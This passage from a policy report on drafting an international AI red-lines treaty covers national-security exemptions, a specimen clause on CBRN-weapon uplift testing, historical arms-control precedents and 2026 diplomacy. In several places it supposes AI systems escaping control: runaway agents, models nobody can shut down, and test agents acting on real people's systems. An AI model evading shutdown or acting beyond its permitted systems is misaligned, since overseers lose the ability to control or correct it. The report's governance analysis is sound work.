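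Eleven jurisdictions in the sample also have a government evaluation body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. AISI has no statutory mandate, so it can publish an alarming result but cannot order the developer to change the model. Even the AI Office has no specific duty in the mapped texts to monitor for breaches of a prohibition.

Voluntary access can also make evaluators cautious, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse to cooperate next time. Developers can reply that they know their models best and that weapons tests involve information few people should see. Those arguments support using a small number of vetted evaluators, but they do not support self-assessment, which 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions use. Thirty provisions allow an independent third party, and some of those leave the choice open.

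South Korea may soon have a stronger arrangement for the largest models. A draft notice described by Baker Botts would require their developers to submit safety results to the science ministry within three months of confirmation and again every year, and to report serious incidents within seven days. But a company can release a model and sell it to millions of people in three months, so a treaty should require the results before release.

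A failed test must trigger the consequence, even if nobody has been hurt. According to the US International Trade Administration, South Korea's grace period on fines generally covers investigations too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. That makes sense for a new law on ordinary products, but for the severe dangers it would exempt the cases that a red line should catch early. The EU's powers to restrict or withdraw a model are a better basis for a treaty. The treaty should also penalize skipping the test, because an inspector can prove much more easily that a test never happened than that a model is too dangerous.

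### What a national-security exception would leave

Governments will almost certainly ask for a national security exception, and its wording will determine how much the prohibition still covers. Three existing laws show the range of options.

| Text | What it exempts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes | Only systems sold or used "exclusively" for those purposes |
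| South Korea's Act, Article 4 | AI solely for national defence or security | Only as specified in a presidential decree |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Activities "related to" national security interests, and all matters of national defence | Security activities must respect international law and democratic institutions |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the AI Act's exemption applies "where and in so far" a system is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses it. If a developer sells a model to the public and an adapted copy to a defence ministry, only the ministry's copy is exempt. But according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, which matters for a system that police use against both terrorists and ordinary criminals.

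English summaries of the South Korean law differ by one word on its exemption for defence and security. According to NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the exemption covers AI "developed or used" solely for those purposes, while Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used". With "or", a commercial system that only the army uses would be exempt, while with "and" it would be exempt only if the developer had also built it for that purpose. Korean civil society groups have objected to exempting these systems at all (APC, 2025). The decree is the useful part for a treaty, because a government that must specify its exemptions in advance cannot invent one once an inspection begins.

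The convention's wording is the loosest. Its text (Council of Europe, 2024) does not require a state to apply the rules to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government could argue that all of a frontier developer's work is related to security because the army depends on the developer's models. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies regardless of the type of entity, so private companies could benefit too.

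The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In a prohibition on loss of control, this exemption would exclude most internal models, even though developers could lose control of a model before releasing it. AISI's tests might still be covered, since its agents acted on real people's systems.

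A broad exception would do the most damage on loss of control, because a system that nobody can shut down is just as dangerous if an army built it, and the most capable models may go to security agencies before anyone else. A utility could also try to escape an infrastructure clause by describing its grid as a matter of national security, as many governments already do. The exception would do less damage on chemical and biological weapons, because state programmes would remain illegal under the older conventions, and the condition that exempt activities must respect international law would confirm this.

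A better exception would keep the prohibition but relax the inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no national-security exemption from its ban, but its "managed access" rules let a state protect secrets while inspectors check a site. An AI agreement could let a state test its listed defence models itself, in secret, and report only whether they passed. This would be weak verification because other governments would have to trust the report, but the state would still have accepted that the ban applies to it.

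### A specimen clause on CBRN uplift

The following clause is deliberately short. It assumes a treaty secretariat and a national authority in each country, and the letters in brackets stand for figures that negotiators would have to supply.

> 1. Each Party shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from releasing an AI model that they know, or have reason to know, gives substantial help in making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
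>
> 2. In a test under paragraph 3, help counts as substantial unless the result shows that the model multiplies users' success by less than [X], compared with public sources other than AI models.
>
> 3. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the Secretariat designates, shall have it tested before release. The test shall include novices and trained users, and shall disable any safeguard that a user could remove.
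>
> 4. An evaluator appointed by the national authority shall conduct the test, with full access for at least [Y] weeks, and send the result to the authority and the Secretariat.
>
> 5. The national authority shall block or withdraw a model that fails the test, and shall fine anyone who releases a model without a required test.
>
> 6. A Party may itself test models that it has listed in advance as exclusively for national defence, and report only whether they passed. The other paragraphs still apply to those models.

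Three of the six elements come from law, and two come from the practice of companies and evaluators. A drafter can borrow a form for the threshold, but not a figure.

| Element | Source | Where it comes from | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing forbidden | Law | "Reason to know" in the UK's Biological Weapons Act, and New York's short-lived ban on deployment | A ruling that applies either rule to an AI model |
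| Threshold | None for the figure | The comparison with public tools, from company frameworks and SB 53 | The value of X |
| Test | Company and evaluator practice | Uplift trials, with entry rules from the AI Act | An agreed design for trained users |
| Monitor | Evaluator practice | METR, Apollo Research and AISI | A legal right of access, and the value of Y |
| Consequence | Law | The EU's withdrawal orders and fines | A common level of penalty |
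| Exceptions | Law | "Exclusively" from the AI Act, and advance listing from South Korea | A way to check secret tests |

The clause forbids release, so it does not affect how nuclear-weapon states use their own models on their own arsenals. The Secretariat has the power to designate models so that it can cover specialised biology tools that fall below 10²⁵ operations. Paragraph 3 would be hardest on developers who publish their models' weights, because their models would have to pass the test without most of their safeguards.

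Experiments alone cannot determine X. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to make a weapon, and one in a hundred succeeds without AI. A model that doubles their chances would add one successful attack per decade. If a thousand people a year tried, the same model would add ten attacks a year. Nobody has reliable figures for how many people would try or how many would succeed, so the parties would have to agree on X by political judgment and revise it as the evidence improves.

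## Whether to negotiate before national law exists

A minister who read the specimen clause might ask why other governments would accept in a treaty what almost none of them has enacted at home. International law allows this but does not make it likely. Earlier attempts to ban dangerous technologies internationally give some evidence about whether governments would agree. Some attempts succeeded and others failed, both where national bans already existed and where they did not.

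### National bans before a treaty: the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Sweden, Canada and Norway banned most CFC spray cans between 1978 and 1981. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. It required its parties to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned the gases.

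The national bans helped, but they also made agreement harder. The European Community had capped its capacity to produce CFCs and reduced their use in spray cans by 30 percent. When talks began in the early 1980s, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, while the Europeans proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side wanted the rule it already had, which would cost it nothing and the other side a great deal. The Vienna Convention of 1985 therefore committed its parties to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. The Montreal Protocol finally limited the total amount of CFCs and let each country decide which uses to give up, instead of adopting either side's rule.

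The spray-can bans were therefore more useful as evidence that industry could cope than as a source of wording. American companies also faced legal pressure at home, where a lawsuit by an environmental group had forced the government to consider stricter rules. Producers preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too, and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986.

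Other causes mattered at least as much. Companies could already replace CFCs in spray cans and expected substitutes for most other uses within years. A small number of chemical firms made nearly all CFCs, so governments could count production. The protocol banned imports of CFCs from countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. In 1985, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public before anyone had proved its cause. Frontier AI also has few producers, but when a model's useful skills are also its dangerous ones, nobody can offer a harmless substitute.

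### A treaty without national bans: blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They put the ban in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons. Almost no country had laws on such lasers at the time. The closest thing to national practice was a six-week-old American policy in which the defence secretary renounced them.

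Armies gave up very little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Few had bought such weapons, although a Chinese company was showing one at arms fairs that year, and soldiers had other ways to stop an enemy. The ban was also narrow. Armies could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident, and the text contained nothing on development or production. Although the protocol has no inspections, governments were apparently willing to trust one another because they had so little to gain by cheating and because doctors would notice if soldiers began arriving with burned retinas.

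Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also done years of preparatory work. Sweden raised the subject in 1986, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to study it. The negotiators could draw on this work, although they had no statutes to copy.

Copying the protocol's phrase "specifically designed" would not help with AI. Armies accepted the phrase because it exempted every laser with another purpose. It would also exempt general-purpose models, much as the cybercrime treaties' wording on hacking tools does.

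### National bans without a treaty: human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments banned human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of another person. At least 30 countries had such a ban by 2005. France and Germany proposed a UN convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, and hardly any government defended the practice.

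The talks failed over a different use of the same technique, which was cloning human embryos for medical research without creating a baby, as some scientists wanted to do. The UK and China, among others, allowed this. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban it too, and many of them preferred no treaty to one that seemed to accept research cloning by leaving it out. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the talks. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration that calls on states to ban all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

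The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported even a non-binding text. The UK voted against it, although it had made reproductive cloning a crime four years earlier. The United States had pressed for the widest ban but had no federal ban of its own, because the Senate never passed the one the House had approved twice.

Governments agreed on a narrow ban on reproductive cloning but lost it by tying it to a contested one. Money and military advantage don't explain this failure, since reproductive cloning offered little of either. The Council of Europe had avoided the problem in its 1998 protocol against cloning human beings, which left countries some room to set their own rules on research. The protocol took effect in 2001 and binds the states that ratified it.

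The Global Call's list of six domains could cause the same problem. A government that wants the full list could refuse a treaty on CBRN uplift alone, or a government that objects to limits on self-improvement could reject the whole package. Separate protocols would let the parties agree on one domain while they argue about another.

### Neither: autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human control. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that a UN human rights expert raised the subject in 2013 and that talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began the following year. The negotiators had almost no national law to draw on. A 2012 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it was an internal policy and did not ban any weapon outright.

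The talks made some progress in early September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But American and Russian diplomats had earlier spent about 15 hours cutting safeguards from the text in a closed session, according to a Washington Post report relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). They reportedly deleted the requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations.

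In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the CCW's review conference in November gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. A group of government experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding.

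About 100 countries supported binding measures, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so those three countries could block the measures. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

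The lasers protocol was negotiated under the same treaty and decision rule, with about as little national law behind it, but armies would give up more by accepting limits on autonomous weapons. According to activists, armed drones that can strike on their own are already in use in some places, and the leading military powers expect to need more of them. Compliance is also harder to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and an operator could switch it from one to the other with a software update.

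### How far the comparison goes

| Case | National law first | Outcome | Cost to the leading states | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Spray-can bans in several countries | Binding treaty, 1987 | Moderate and falling | Fairly easy |
| Blinding lasers | Almost none | Binding treaty, 1995 | Low | Use would be visible, but no inspections |
| Human cloning | Bans in at least 30 countries | Declaration, 2005 | Low for babies, higher for research | Hard, but not why talks failed |
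| Autonomous weapons | Almost none | Talks until 2028 | High | Hard |

Governments can agree on a prohibition before they have national law, as they did with blinding lasers. Nor do widespread national bans always lead to a treaty, as the case of cloning shows.

The comparison cannot show that national law makes no difference, because its four cases were chosen to give one example of each combination. Even if 18 of 20 negotiations had succeeded with national law already in place and only 2 of 20 without it, a researcher could still have chosen the same four cases. Estimating how much national law helps would require a full list of attempts, including those that diplomats abandoned before they became public.

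The cases suggest that drafters should ask, for each AI domain, whether governments have refused to legislate or have never needed to. The major military powers want to use autonomous weapons, so none has banned them at home and three oppose a treaty. Governments had not legislated on blinding lasers mainly because they had barely begun to buy them, and they gave them up easily.

The prospects for an early agreement on CBRN uplift are encouraging. Older criminal law already covers the people who make the weapons, and no government gains much from letting companies sell strangers help with making them. The prospects are mixed for loss of control. A duty to stop a runaway agent and report it would burden governments little, but a cap on training would deny the United States and China capabilities that both are racing to obtain. Infrastructure is more like autonomous weapons than it first appears,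 because governments want the efficiency that AI control may bring to their own grids.

### Arguments about the order

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Much of what their inventory found missing would be useful whatever a treaty eventually prohibits. Canada, for instance, could give its AI safety institute legal powers over test results without consulting other countries. The researchers doubt that middle powers acting alone could write a treaty that constrains frontier developers, but think these countries could build the machinery such a treaty would need.

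The weakness of this plan is that the developers are abroad. A country without a frontier developer faces companies that, in the researchers' words, "it cannot license or tax". It can threaten to close its market, but a company may leave a small market rather than change its model. According to The Future Society, participants in the Athens Roundtable's London session expected companies to lobby against red lines and threaten to withdraw services, and worried that this would set off a race to the bottom. That fear is a reason for countries to act together, but domestic preparation is still worthwhile.

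The London discussions also pointed to a gradual route, in which countries align their rules through model laws, which parliaments can copy and adapt, and through public procurement. Neither method requires ratification, and a government can attach conditions to what it buys without passing a statute. Hodes (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects a similar "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared standards and then customer requirements.

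This could work for infrastructure, where public bodies are often the buyers. It is much less suited to loss of control and CBRN weapons. A developer could sell a ministry a restricted model and offer the public a different one, and purchasing contracts do not cover a model that the developer uses only in-house. National texts have also not converged on their own so far, as those on loss of control show.

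The Global Call's organisers take the opposite view. They argue that a state will not bind itself alone, because its rivals would gain whatever it gave up. New York's ban on deploying dangerous models lasted about a week, which gives this some support. But the claim is too strong as a general rule. The United States banned CFC spray cans years before there was a treaty, and the European Union gave the Commission power to withdraw dangerous models while other governments were still discussing principles. States do bind themselves alone when they have little to lose, and the EU has no company at the frontier. The organisers' argument is most convincing for limits on development, where a government would be holding back its own leading companies.

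Schwab and colleagues take their main sceptical case from Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and instead govern how people deploy AI. He points to repeated delays in the EU AI Act and to how politically difficult it is to enforce against American companies. He also argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He says foreign regulation of technology once worked because few politicians paid attention to it, which is no longer true for AI.

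Events in the autumn of 2026 mostly support his reading of Washington. His remedy fits infrastructure well, because any country can decide what its own utilities may install, but it does little about CBRN weapons or loss of control. Brazil can regulate every chatbot in Brazil and still be exposed to a pathogen made abroad with a model's help. If countries give up on controlling developers, they have to accept whatever the developers' home governments decide about those dangers.

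Chatham House researchers (Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) are more pessimistic about timing. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, they find that meaningful global coordination is currently blocked because private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and institutions have no enforcement power. They expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

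A good example of such an agreement is the convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. They could act that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. However, the convention requires countries to warn one another and does not ban any kind of reactor. A crisis can also lead governments to adopt a bad text if nobody has prepared a better one beforehand.

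The argument from crisis is therefore a reason to draft now, even for someone who expects no signatures soon. It is weaker for loss of control, where the crisis could be the event the treaty was meant to prevent. Governments also may not recognise a crisis when it comes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July 2026. Governments responded with appeals, talks and voluntary promises.

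### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

| Agreement | Is it binding? | Does it cover the three domains? |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI declaration, February | No | No, it concerns military use |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | No | They can discuss all three but prohibit nothing |
| White House accord, September | No | Only through companies' general controls and audits |
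| US-China dialogue and alert channel | No binding text published | Possibly loss of control, through incident alerts |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November | No, and unwritten | Human control, but only of military AI |

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar text in Seoul in 2024, so even this voluntary process had lost support.

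In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI: a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments meet once a year. The panel is meant to inform policy, not prescribe it. It could still help a drafter, because governments would find it harder to dismiss a UN panel's finding on how much models help with biological weapons than a developer's own. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

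The Dialogue's main advantage is that every country can attend. Dwan told Goldberg that developing countries were suspicious of AI safety during earlier UN talks on digital cooperation and asked whether it was a way to deny them the technology. Some feared a new version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its two classes of members. She now sees growing agreement that governments need to discuss safety and risk. The one existing AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, did little to include these countries. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and none was African. A drafter who wants African or South Asian parties should invite them before the text is finished and offer something in return, such as access to safety tests or computing power.

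The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is an agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, not between states. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could be useful to a treaty later, but for now it would check each company only against the controls that company has chosen.

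The talks between the United States and China matter most, but their results are the hardest to determine. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use it to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alerts would be close to the reporting half of a loss-of-control clause, but without any duty to stop the system. It is not clear from his remarks whether a runaway civilian agent would count as a serious incident.

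After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He did not define "major", and the word leaves room for autonomy in smaller actions. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's state-run press, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

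A drafter should not cite this understanding as a precedent for a rule. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the CCW conference ended with the United States still opposed to binding limits on autonomous weapons, and in September its diplomats had reportedly struck out human verification of targets. But both presidents have now used or accepted the phrase "human control", so neither government could easily object to it in a preamble. The operative clauses would still need to specify who must be able to stop what.

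Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A report of 10 November by AI100, a Stanford research project, concludes that rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that AI100 also found that summit declarations have neither legal force nor any effect on norms. This is correct about legal force but a little harsh about norms, because the companies' promises at Seoul in 2024 gave later legislators a structure of published frameworks and thresholds to copy. Still, no declaration has yet led a government to forbid anything in the three domains.

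### Treaty, declaration or model law

A treaty binds governments, but it takes the longest of the three. The protocol on blinding lasers needed 20 ratifications and took effect almost three years after its adoption, although hardly anyone objected. At that pace, an AI treaty agreed at the end of 2027 would take effect in late 2030, when models would be far more capable than those the negotiators had tested. Governments can shorten the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally after signature, if their constitutions allow it.

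A declaration is quick and can include governments that would refuse a treaty. It is worth having if the leading AI states support it, because officials can later hold those states to its description of the danger. It is worth less if they stay out, and a badly divided vote can do harm. After the UN adopted its 2005 declaration against research cloning, a government that wanted to permit such research could point out that most UN members had not supported the declaration.

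Model laws work best where each country can act on its own. More than 80 countries, for example, have based legislation on the UN's 1985 model law on commercial arbitration. A model law on AI in power grids and water systems would let energy ministries share definitions and safety drills without negotiating a new inspection body. Adopting the same law in countries without a frontier developer would do little about the training of dangerous models.

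Governments can also adopt these forms in sequence. The 1985 Vienna Convention created a framework without limits, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The CCW has the same structure, with a short main treaty and a separate protocol for each type of weapon. An AI framework convention could begin with definitions, incident reports and a scientific body, then add a protocol on CBRN uplift as soon as enough governments would sign one. The danger is that governments settle for the framework and never write the protocols. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons fear roughly the same outcome for their own effort.

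A protocol can also be written so that no state has to bind itself alone. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it had at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986. A country could therefore ratify early without giving its competitors an advantage. A protocol limiting AI development could likewise take effect only when its parties host two-thirds of the computing power used to train frontier models.

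The condition would give the United States a veto, since it hosts well over a third of that computing power. The veto would do little harm to a cap on development, because a cap would not achieve much without the United States. But the condition would be a mistake for the duty to stop and report a runaway agent, or for the ban on releasing models that help with CBRN weapons, since a coalition ready to adopt those rules would only lose time by waiting for the United States.
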